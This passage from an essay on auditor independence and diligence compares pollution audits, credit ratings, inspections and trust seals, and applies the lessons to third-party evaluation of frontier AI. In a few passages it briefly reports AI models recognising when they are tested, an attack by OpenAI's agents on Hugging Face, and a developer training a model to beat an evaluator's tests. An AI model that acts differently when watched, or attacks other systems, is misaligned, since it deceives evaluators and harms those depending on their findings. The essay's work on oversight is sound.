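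Yet the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Prices also suggested this. People in the trade said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, and factories that disclosed a payment had paid about $480 on average. Most of the factories made textiles, and taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile factory cost about $800. The low fees were informative because the researchers knew what the work cost.

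### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, which covered the cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
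- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within two weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

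The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year the researchers back-checked a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. They could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what a second party found.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney gases. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73 per cent of factories, and readings above the limit for only 7 per cent. Back-checks found 19 per cent of these factories in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

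The back-checks did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if factories had been cleaning up just enough to comply. They also showed more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted only to protect dirty clients would have had no reason to make clean ones look worse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a figure slightly under the limit because it was cheaper than taking a proper sample. If so, the auditors failed at both discovery and reporting, because once they had agreed to pass a factory they had no need to measure anything.

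False reporting fell a lot under the new system but did not stop. Auditors still put 39 per cent of factories in the narrow band, while the back-checks put 14 per cent there.

If we assume that auditors never reported a violation that didn't exist, we can roughly calculate audit quality from the regression estimates for all pollutants together.

| | Factory chose and paid | New system |
|---|---|---|
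| Readings above the limit, according to back-checks | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit, according to auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |
| Chance that a reading reported as legal was above the limit | 34% | 8% |

Under the usual system, a passing result gave the regulator very little information. Knowing about a pass lowered the probability of a violation from 44 per cent to 34 per cent, compared with a drop from 39 per cent to 8 per cent under the new system.

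Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters harder that day. This may explain part of the gap between audits and back-checks, but it is unlikely to explain the improvement under the new system, because both groups had the same warning.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year). Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system. Adjusting for actual pollution, using the back-checks, gives an estimate in the same direction, but it is less precise and not statistically significant. Still, each firm had the same name, size and credentials whichever factory it visited, so a reader who judged it by such features would have trusted its reports equally under both systems and been badly wrong under one of them. A reader of an AI evaluation should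 therefore ask how the evaluator got that particular job as well as what sort of organisation it is.

### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the factories they could reach. Those under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group accounted for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings cut the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, since the same factories had bad records before.

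The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. These factories probably cut pollution because they had the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator's files show that it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than a tenth of cases when inspectors found a factory slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit. An accurate AI audit may likewise do little to change a developer's conduct if nobody acts on the findings.

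### Which part of the package worked?

The researchers applied random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and write the same report, or share the money with the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, an auditor would weigh the risk of being caught by a back-check against the business that a reputation for leniency brings. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling may still skip it.

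Timing gives some evidence about which parts of the new system mattered. Reported pollution under the system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Something else could have changed at the same moment, but the jump is large and Duflo and colleagues found it under several assumptions about the underlying trend. Tentative evidence suggests that back-checks mattered too. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a back-check at an ordinary factory became more accurate at such factories, presumably because they realised someone might check them there too.

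Higher pay alone is unlikely to have had much effect. The new fee was about $420 more than the average payment under the old system, but an auditor that switched from inventing readings to taking them would have spent about $520 more on travel and samples. Many auditors would have made more money by accepting the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

The experiment therefore shows that changing the whole arrangement can make the same auditors much more truthful. It doesn't show that payment by the auditee had corrupted them, or that a central fund would help if nothing else changed.

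The percentages are a poor guide to AI auditing because nobody has shown that AI evaluators sell invented results. An AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to soften a finding or leave an awkward area untested, and either would be hard to detect with a back-check. Duflo and colleagues also note that reputation may do more to keep auditors honest in markets with few firms, but that it has not been enough in the United States without regulatory oversight. Arthur Andersen, for example, was one of only five large accounting firms when it approved Enron's accounts.

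### Bond ratings and car inspections

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They once charged investors for these judgements, but later began to charge the issuers, the companies and governments that sell the bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two main agencies, which switched at different times. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's.

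Both agencies rated the same bonds, so the gap can't come from one agency having better clients. The higher ratings weren't necessarily worse, since Standard & Poor's may have been too strict before. But its ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, which is where a conflict of interest should matter most. Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues cite, found something similar when they compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

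Choosing among auditors can distort the published results even when every auditor is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that gets several ratings and publishes only the best. Honest agencies disagree more about complicated assets, so the issuer gains more by shopping around, and adding agencies makes the problem worse.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and three honest evaluators each have an independent 40 per cent chance of missing it. If the developer can choose which report to publish, there is a 78 per cent chance that it will have a clean one. If all three evaluators publish, the chance that every report is clean is only 6 per cent. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators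 signed a letter in September 2026 urging developers to give access to several evaluation groups and to use evaluators with full editorial control. The two requests belong together because, in this example, adding evaluators makes a misleading clean result less likely only if the developer can't choose which reports are published.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied competition among car inspectors using 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Places where stations cluster may differ in other ways, so competition may not explain all of this, but the pattern is consistent with drivers choosing their station and preferring to pass. Bringing in more evaluators may therefore not improve AI auditing by itself, because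 if developers choose among them, new entrants may compete to be easy to work with.

### Payment, selection, renewal and access

Paying an auditor gives the auditee influence mainly when it can choose to stop paying. A factory that must pay a fixed fee to an auditor it didn't choose and can't dismiss has little leverage over that auditor. A developer that controls an evaluator's access puts similar pressure on the evaluator, even if the evaluator takes no fee.

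CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit evaluator, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had told her they watch what they say in the hope that developers will invite them back.

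The table shows which kinds of pressure remain under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can the developer pick a lenient evaluator? | Can it cut off future audit fees? | Can it restrict access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared fund pays, developer chooses | Yes | Yes, by choosing another evaluator | Yes |
| Outside body assigns, developer pays a set fee | No | No | Yes |
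| Outside body assigns, shared fund pays, law guarantees access | No | No | Only by breaking the law |

A shared fund changes little in the second row because the evaluator still has to please the developer to get the fund's money. Assignment does more, even if the developer pays. Adding a central fund is still useful because it makes it harder for a developer to pay late or dispute the bill, and it can pay for resources that the developer might otherwise provide itself. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. A fund could buy such credits, but it couldn't give the evaluator access to internal records that the developer refused to share.

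No arrangement in the table removes every incentive to please the developer. An assigned evaluator may still want a consulting contract or a grant from the developer, so the rules would have to cover those too.

### Proposals for frontier AI

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, is the most detailed proposal covering both how auditors are paid and who assigns them. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose that the US government create a clearinghouse to accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to audits. AI companies that opt in would pay fees to finance it, and one aim is to give new auditing firms steady funding.

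The weak point is that developers opt in. If they can also leave, the clearinghouse has its own clients to keep, and it might assign gentler auditors or relax its standards to avoid losing a large one. But joining a strict scheme could be a signal in Spence's sense, because a developer hoping to find a lenient auditor loses much more by giving up the choice than one that expects to pass under any competent auditor.

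Pooled funding has support even apart from the rest of the plan. Siegel Singh told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool the money for evaluators. She compared the present system with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could in effect shop for a rating. The developer Anthropic has also endorsed pooling. That concedes less than accepting an assigned auditor would, because under pooling alone a developer can still choose its evaluator and control access.

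California has gone further towards assignment, but only in a recommendation. The laws it enacted in September 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to have an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). In November the state's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written in consultation with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. According to the Governor's summary, the report recommends compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

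The agency recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, CalMatters reports. It advises the state only to consider having officials match auditors to evaluations. Licensed auditors would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers would then have less control over what an evaluator can see and whom it can tell, and that control matters as much as the fee. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature acts.

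The agency also suggests a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The proceeds would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than to the auditors, so the plan seems to assume that developers will keep paying auditors directly. The surcharge could give developers a small extra reason to buy less auditing. Neither point would matter much if the state also assigned the auditors and fixed the scope of their work.

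### Would an assigned auditor know enough?

Developers may know better than an official which evaluator can test for a particular danger. That knowledge hardly mattered in Gujarat, because every certified team followed the same standard procedure for sampling water and gas. AI evaluation needs a much wider range of skills. Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues list fields from cybersecurity to mental health.

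An assigned evaluator can be less skilled and still do a better audit. Suppose the developer's choice has an 80 per cent chance of discovering a serious fault and a 50 per cent chance of reporting it once found. Its audit quality, the chance that it both discovers and reports the fault, is then 40 per cent. An assigned evaluator that reports 90 per cent of what it finds would do better only if its chance of discovery were above 44 per cent. The official should therefore draw at random from the evaluators qualified for each type of test. Each draw could cover several releases, since Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs time to learn about a client.

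### Public bodies have interests too

A government may want its AI industry to grow, may use the models itself, or may dislike a developer for political reasons. A body that assigns all the work could have more influence over evaluators than any single developer has now. Garcia and Siegel Singh acknowledge part of this problem. They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and they ask Congress to ensure these agencies can still play a meaningful role in overseeing private auditors. Their clearinghouse would be a federal body, so it might be subject to the same influence.

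The Gujarat experiment did not test this, because the researchers assigned the auditors themselves and paid them with money raised for the study. Officials might have made exceptions for well-connected factories had they run the scheme. A published rule for the random draw would give officials less discretion to reward or punish an evaluator. If several governments and companies committed funding years ahead, it would be harder for any one of them to retaliate by withdrawing its share.

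### Too few evaluators to choose from

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors to draw from. Between 34 and 42 audit firms were active in the experiment each year, and more firms offered to join the new system than it could use. In frontier AI, there may be only three or four organisations qualified for a given test. If one has a grant from the developer and another helped design the safeguard being tested, only one or two will be left.

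Assigning evaluators to developers would still do some good in so small a market. In a fair draw among three evaluators, each has a one-in-three chance of the next audit, whatever it wrote in the last one. Even a sole qualified evaluator would be freer if the developer had to accept it. But the body in charge could hardly revoke that evaluator's licence for poor work, because nobody could replace it. New evaluators would help here, and the car inspections suggest that they would do more good if developers no longer chose their own evaluators.

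### Would developers cooperate less?

Developers might tell an assigned auditor only what the law requires. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed to satisfy a legal requirement, which can make it harder for assessors to get support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries instead about voluntary testing, which a company can use to reassure the public without looking hard for problems.

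Factories in Gujarat did not noticeably withdraw from audits when their auditors were assigned. Those with assigned auditors submitted 70 per cent of the required reports in both years, compared with 74 per cent in the first year and 64 per cent in the second for the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. But a factory that submitted nothing risked closure, and an auditor needs little help from the owner to measure the gas in a chimney. An AI evaluator may need engineers to explain how a safeguard works, or to mention an internal test that the evaluator doesn't know to ask for, and guaranteed access to models and documents would not ensure that they do.

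A developer that wants frank advice could keep hiring specialists of its choice to improve its testing, while a separate, assigned auditor with access to the specialists' work writes the report for outsiders.

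## Which signs of diligence can a reader check?

An independent auditor can still do careless work. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) reports that only weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a standard for working conditions that those exits and windows clearly violated.

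To judge an auditor's diligence, a reader can examine what went into the audit (hours, staff and access) or what came out of it (tests, evidence, faults found and stated limits). The inputs are easier to count, but an auditor can waste them. The outputs are closer to what the reader cares about, although they also depend on the auditee.

### Hours of work

Some of the most direct evidence that hours matter comes from Greece, where *Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) examined the hours worked on 9,738 audits between 1994 and 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, their clients' abnormal accruals were more often positive, and the positive ones were larger, which suggests that managers had raised reported profits. These clients were also more likely to push their earnings up to zero or just above it. *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours* found that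 auditors in Italy worked more hours after companies adopted international accounting rules, and that abnormal accruals were smaller where auditors had worked longer.

Auditors may spend more time on a company when its records look suspicious, which would make long audits look worse than they are. A company that wants to manipulate its accounts may also choose an auditor that does little work, which would make short audits look worse. Caramanis and Lennox's results held after they adjusted for hours and manipulation influencing each other, but their measure of quality still has the weaknesses of all accrual measures.

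More hours do not always mean a better audit, because an auditor new to a client spends some of them learning how the client works. A reader should therefore compare hours only between audits of similar difficulty by auditors with similar experience. A very low number of hours is easier to interpret. If a report describes 400 tests that each need an hour of an expert's attention, but the auditor worked only 100 hours, the auditor either skipped some of the tests or did them badly.

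The value of an extra day also depends on the evaluator's skill, tools and access. If a skilled evaluator has a 10 per cent chance each day of finding a certain dangerous capability, the chance that it has found it is 27 per cent after three days, 65 per cent after ten and 88 per cent after twenty. An evaluator with poor tools or too little access might have a 1 per cent chance each day, and would then need about 105 days to do as well as the first did in ten.

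### Who does the work

Short and colleagues studied what kind of audit team reports the most violations. They used the records of a large company that inspects factories for Western brands, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They counted violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety, but left out rules that auditors interpreted differently in different countries. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

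| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more of the company's courses | 0.14 more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| A team member had a graduate degree | No significant difference |
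| The factory had no warning | 0.2 more, but not significant |

Violations also rose with the number of years the longest-serving team member had worked for the company, though each extra year added less than the one before.

These comparisons are more convincing than most in financial auditing, because Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself at other times. The company also told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. So it is unlikely that the better-trained teams simply went to worse factories.

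However, nobody rechecked the audits, so a team that reported more violations was not necessarily more accurate. Short and colleagues cite research that found new government inspectors tend to report everything because they lack the confidence to judge what is dangerous. That is less of a worry here, since a locked fire exit is a serious fault whoever finds it, and more experienced teams reported more violations.

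The effects are also small. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. That difference matters to a company that commissions thousands of audits, but a reader can infer little from it about any one audit. Still, training in the work itself predicted more findings, while graduate degrees, which evaluators are more likely to advertise, did not.

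The result for female auditors may not carry over to AI. Auditors told Short and colleagues that most factory workers were women, who talked more openly to other women, but an AI evaluator that tests a model gets little of its evidence from interviews. The result still suggests that a team should include people who can get different kinds of evidence. In AI, that might mean a biologist and a security engineer as well as machine learning specialists.

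The finding about returning auditors is relevant to any evaluator that sends the same people back. Jin and Lee found a larger effect in restaurant inspections, where a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than an inspector on a second visit. They think inspectors pay more attention the first time. The effect may have been smaller for factory teams because a team with one returning member could also include newcomers. Jin and Lee also say that restaurants learn what a particular inspector cares about and focus on it. A developer that has read an evaluator's last report can do the same, so a better result on the same tests could mean the developer fixed only what it expected the evaluator to check.

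### Tired inspectors

A skilled inspector may still miss things on a busy day. Ibanez and Toffel studied this using 12,017 food-safety inspections. According to Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018), 86 inspectors carried them out at 3,399 restaurants, shops and schools in Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey.

Ibanez and Toffel (2017) found, in an early draft of *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, that inspectors reported 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. At that rate, they would report about 9 per cent fewer at the fourth place they visited than if they had gone there first. The decline was not explained by inspectors leaving the cleaner places until last, since it remained when Ibanez and Toffel checked for this. Inspectors also reported about 5 per cent fewer violations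 when an inspection might keep them at work later than usual.

Each extra violation inspectors found at one place also raised the number they reported at the next by about 1.5 per cent, even though the two places were unrelated. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a dirty kitchen makes inspectors expect more violations at the next one.

The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), measures tiredness by the time an inspector had already spent inspecting that day, and again finds that reports became more lenient as that time increased. It estimates that inspectors could detect 11 per cent more violations, raising the average number reported from 2.42 to 2.69. Tiredness accounts for only part of this increase. Ibanez and Toffel explain in the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* that the estimate assumes both that tiredness and late finishes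 stop mattering and that the extra alertness after a bad inspection doubles.

Workload can also make inspectors less willing to report what they find. In Arizona, a poor rating required follow-up inspections of the restaurant, and an official told the Arizona Daily Star that this could discourage inspectors from noting enough violations to justify that rating. Inspectors there averaged 270 restaurant inspections in 2017, and four did more than 500. An AI evaluator that finds a serious fault may have to repeat its tests, answer the developer's objections and test the repaired model without more time or money. The extra work may give it a motive to decide that an ambiguous result is not a fault, even if it has no reason to please the developer.

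Software can run many of the tests on an AI model overnight, but people still have to decide what to test and read what the model did. They may have to do this for several developers that plan to release models in the same month. The number of people on an audit is therefore a better sign of diligence if the reader also knows what else they were working on.

### The American attempt to publish such figures

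Investors in US companies came close to getting figures on the staffing of each audit. In November 2024 the audit regulator, the PCAOB, adopted rules that would have made audit firms report standard measures, some for the whole firm and others for individual audits. The measures covered eight areas:

- the share of the work that partners and managers did;
- staff workload;
- training;
- years of experience;
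- experience in the client's industry;
- staff retention;
- how much of the work came before the end of the client's financial year;
- past restatements.

The regulator had first proposed 11 areas. It dropped three after consultation, simplified the calculations and gave firms more room to explain their figures, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm Reporting Standards*. Related rules would have required firms to submit financial statements and to report more about their fees, ownership and management, according to a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, *PCAOB Withdraws Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics and Firm Reporting* (2025).

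Investor groups had long asked for something like this. Shareholders vote on whether to approve a company's auditor, and these groups said they needed more consistent information to vote on, according to Thomson Reuters' *In a win for audit firms PCAOB withdraws transparency rules*. With the new figures, a shareholder could have seen that partners did 2 per cent of the work on one bank's audit and 6 per cent on a similar bank's.

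Many of the largest audit firms opposed the rules, as did the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025) quotes the AICPA's warning that the rules could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing public companies. The concern is reasonable because a firm with three listed clients needs much the same reporting system as one with thirty, and has less income to pay for it.

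The regulator withdrew the rules on 11 February 2025, before the SEC had decided whether to approve them (Bramwell, 2025, *PCAOB Pulls Rules on Audit Firm Metrics*). Audit firms would not have started reporting until late 2028 at the earliest, so investors never saw any of the figures. The regulator said it would do more work on the rules, but Thomson Reuters doubted that a revised version would appear within four years. The board's membership has since changed, and at a meeting in 2026 a board member asked whether the regulator should adopt a formal definition of audit quality (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*).

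Company directors depend less on published figures because they can question the auditor. The regulator interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, who said they judged auditors partly by inspection reports and partly by informal discussions with management. They also valued access to technical specialists and continuity in the audit team (Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*). A familiar team causes less disruption, but the factory and restaurant studies suggest it may also report fewer problems.

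AI evaluators could easily publish similar figures, because they do few audits and probably record their staff's time already. Readers would find these figures harder to interpret, though. An investor can compare one bank's audit with those of other banks, but a three-week test of a new model may have no similar audit to compare it with. The most useful comparison may be with the same evaluator's previous audit of the same developer. If the new model can do much more but the evaluator spent half as long testing it, readers have good reason to ask why.

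### One decisive check

An auditor can spend thousands of hours on an audit and still omit the check that would have exposed a fraud. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, had audited it for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that month that between 2016 and 2018 EY had failed to ask a bank in Singapore directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY said there were clear signs of an elaborate fraud in which several parties around the world had set out to deceive.

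Asking a bank to confirm a balance is routine and takes little time. The auditor sends the request itself and gets the answer directly from the bank, so the client can't alter it. A dishonest bank employee could still lie, or the client could supply a false address for the bank, but the client then has to recruit or deceive somebody outside the company, which is harder than forging a document. If the auditor only compares the client's documents with one another, even many more hours of work may not reveal that they are forged.

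Readers can often judge an auditor's diligence better by checking whether the crucial evidence came through the auditee than by checking how long the auditor worked. For example, an AI developer might tell an auditor that the model being tested is the one customers will get. The auditor could check this by calculating a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if the files change, and comparing it with the fingerprint of the released model. The auditor would also have to check the instructions and filters that the developer adds around the model, because these can change its behaviour without changing its files. Similarly, a developer might only summarise its own test results, or it might let the auditor read the original records and choose which tests to repeat.

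A reader can check a report's wording to see whether the auditors say they confirmed a fact themselves or were told it by the developer. "We confirmed that this was the release version" indicates much more evidence than "The developer informed us that this was the release version", though either might appear in a methods paragraph that most readers skip.

### What evaluators say about their own effort

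Three evaluations from 2025 show how much these details matter. In April, METR reported on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which it had been able to access starting three weeks before their release. It said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It expected that more effort to draw out the model's capabilities would have produced higher scores, so a reader should treat METR's scores as a minimum.

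METR had more information when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 that August. OpenAI gave it records of the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about the model and its training. The records showed that the model sometimes recognised it was being tested, which METR might not have discovered from the model's final answers alone. If a model can tell when it is being tested, its behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. METR's conclusions about risk also relied partly on OpenAI's answers, so on those points the reader has to trust OpenAI as well as METR.

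In the third evaluation, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that was not on sale, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic published this advice in May 2025 in the system card for the finished model, and said it had since fixed a flaw in the early version. Apollo's willingness to give that advice is good evidence of its diligence and independence. But its findings do not show how the released version behaves, and Anthropic's statement that it fixed the flaw does not replace a second test by Apollo.

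| | METR on o3 | METR on GPT-5 | Apollo on Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What helps the reader | METR says how it limited its effort | METR could read records of the model's reasoning | Apollo reported a serious fault |
| What the reader should allow for | Better tools might have raised the scores | Some conclusions relied on OpenAI's answers | Apollo tested an early version |

Even when a report says the audit took "three weeks", readers can't tell how much testing the auditors did. In three weeks, two people working full time work about 240 hours in total, and ten people work about 1,200. Some of that time may go to getting the tests to run or waiting for the developer to restore access.

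A reader can also check how many attempts the evaluator gave the model. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts will probably fail if it gets only one, but it has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If a criminal could try twenty times, a report based on single attempts will greatly understate the danger. The evaluator should also say whether it could retrain the model to stop it refusing dangerous requests, because an evaluator that could not do so may have mistaken refusals for inability.

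Access to the training data helps an evaluator interpret the results. A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data, which makes it look more capable than it is. Overestimating a safeguard can be more dangerous. If the developer trained the model to resist the attacks the evaluator uses, the safeguard will look stronger than it would against a new attack. An evaluator that cannot search the training data can reduce this problem by writing new tests and keeping them secret from the developer, and it should say whether it did.

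An evaluator's stated limits are useful to the reader only if they are specific. "No evaluation can rule out all risks" doesn't help, because it is true of every audit. But if the evaluator writes "We could not test the version that browses the web," a hospital that wants to use that version knows the report does not cover it.

### What to make of many findings or none

A long list of faults may come from a diligent auditor or a bad system. In the factory audits, auditors found nearly one fewer violation in a factory's second audit than in its first, and nearly three fewer in its fourth. Part of that decline was probably due to factories fixing what the auditors had found. A reader who judged the auditors by their number of findings would have rated them lower partly because their audits had worked.

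Reported minor faults can be a useful sign of diligence, because nearly every complicated system has some. Suppose diligent auditors report at least one minor fault in 90 per cent of audits and lax auditors do so in 40 per cent. If a reader initially thinks the two types are equally likely, a report that mentions no faults should lower the estimated chance that the auditor is diligent to 14 per cent. If the system is unusually good and those rates are 30 and 10 per cent, the chance falls only to 44 per cent. The sign is therefore most useful when the reader has other reasons to expect faults, for example because the model is new and the developer finished it in a hurry.

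A lax auditor can also add a few harmless criticisms to look thorough. This is harder to do in a detailed report, because an evaluator that describes what it tried, what the model did and how often it happened gives the developer and other evaluators a chance to contradict it. If the details are too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can still say how many tests it ran and how many failed, and show the rest to a second evaluator.

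Wording repeated across an evaluator's reports is another warning sign. Evaluators can reasonably reuse the description of their methods, so a reader can compare the parts that ought to differ, such as the reasons for choosing certain tests and the explanation of surprising results. If those are nearly the same for two developers' models, the evaluator may have written its conclusions before it finished testing.

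Results that cluster just on the safe side of a limit also deserve suspicion, as the pollution readings in Gujarat did. If a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 50 per cent on a test, and its last four models scored 46, 48, 47 and 49, the evaluator may have stopped looking for better ways to draw out the capability as scores got close to the limit. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, such as the models being similar or the developer holding back any model that scored higher. Four results are also weaker evidence than the hundreds of readings in Gujarat. The reader can check whether the evaluator cut the number of attempts or changed its tools as scores approached the limit, and whether the developer set the limit before or after it saw the results.

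When an evaluator finds nothing, the most convincing evidence of its diligence is that its methods can find the fault in a system known to have it. A developer or another evaluator could prepare copies of a model with hidden faults, such as a safeguard that fails when the user writes in a certain language, and mix them with ordinary copies. If the evaluator finds 18 of 20 hidden faults and raises few false alarms, a reader can directly estimate how likely it is to find a fault, which is not possible from hours worked or staff numbers. The estimate may be too high, because people tend to plant faults they already know how to find, and because an evaluator that knows it is being tested may try harder than usual. Somebody other than the organization being audited should therefore choose the faults, and the evaluator should not know which of its audits contain them.

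## What are registration, accreditation and disclosure worth?

Most credentials certify something easier to check than how many hidden faults an auditor can find in a blind test. A registry may confirm only that the auditor exists and has paid a fee. An accreditation body usually reviews the auditor's written procedures and staff qualifications, which are some evidence of competence but don't show whether its past reports were right. Readers can easily take either credential as a sign that they can believe the auditor's next report.

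A mandatory credential also differs from a signal. Suppose 60 of 100 auditors are diligent and 40 are lax, and a licensing rule drives out ten of the lax ones. The share of diligent auditors rises from 60 to 67 per cent, so readers can trust the average auditor a little more. But all 90 remaining auditors have the licence, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

### Why untrustworthy websites bought trust seals

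A voluntary credential can be worse than uninformative. In the early 2000s, websites could pay for a seal of trustworthiness, and the best-known one came from TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with and without seals, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he served. SiteAdvisor gave a new email address to each web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

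| | Number of sites | Share that SiteAdvisor's tests found untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing TRUSTe's seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for site popularity and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which can fail the tests in more ways. He published a later version as *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011).

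He explains the result by adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to the people it ought to keep out. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year for its seal. Suppose a seal costs $5,000. A famous shop that customers already trust might gain only $3,000 from it, while a site that sells its visitors' email addresses might gain $20,000. Only the second would buy the seal. In Spence's example, the signal identifies the better group because it costs the worse group more. Here the price is the same for both sites and the worse one gains more, so the seal identifies the worse site.

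Strict checks could fix this by making the seal hard or impossible for a bad site to get. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own assessments. According to Edelman, it had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to require any change. BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely and its members did better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only three members failed SiteAdvisor's tests. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was in the opposite direction, though also not significant. Strict checks plausibly make a seal informative, but this comparison is weak evidence that they do.

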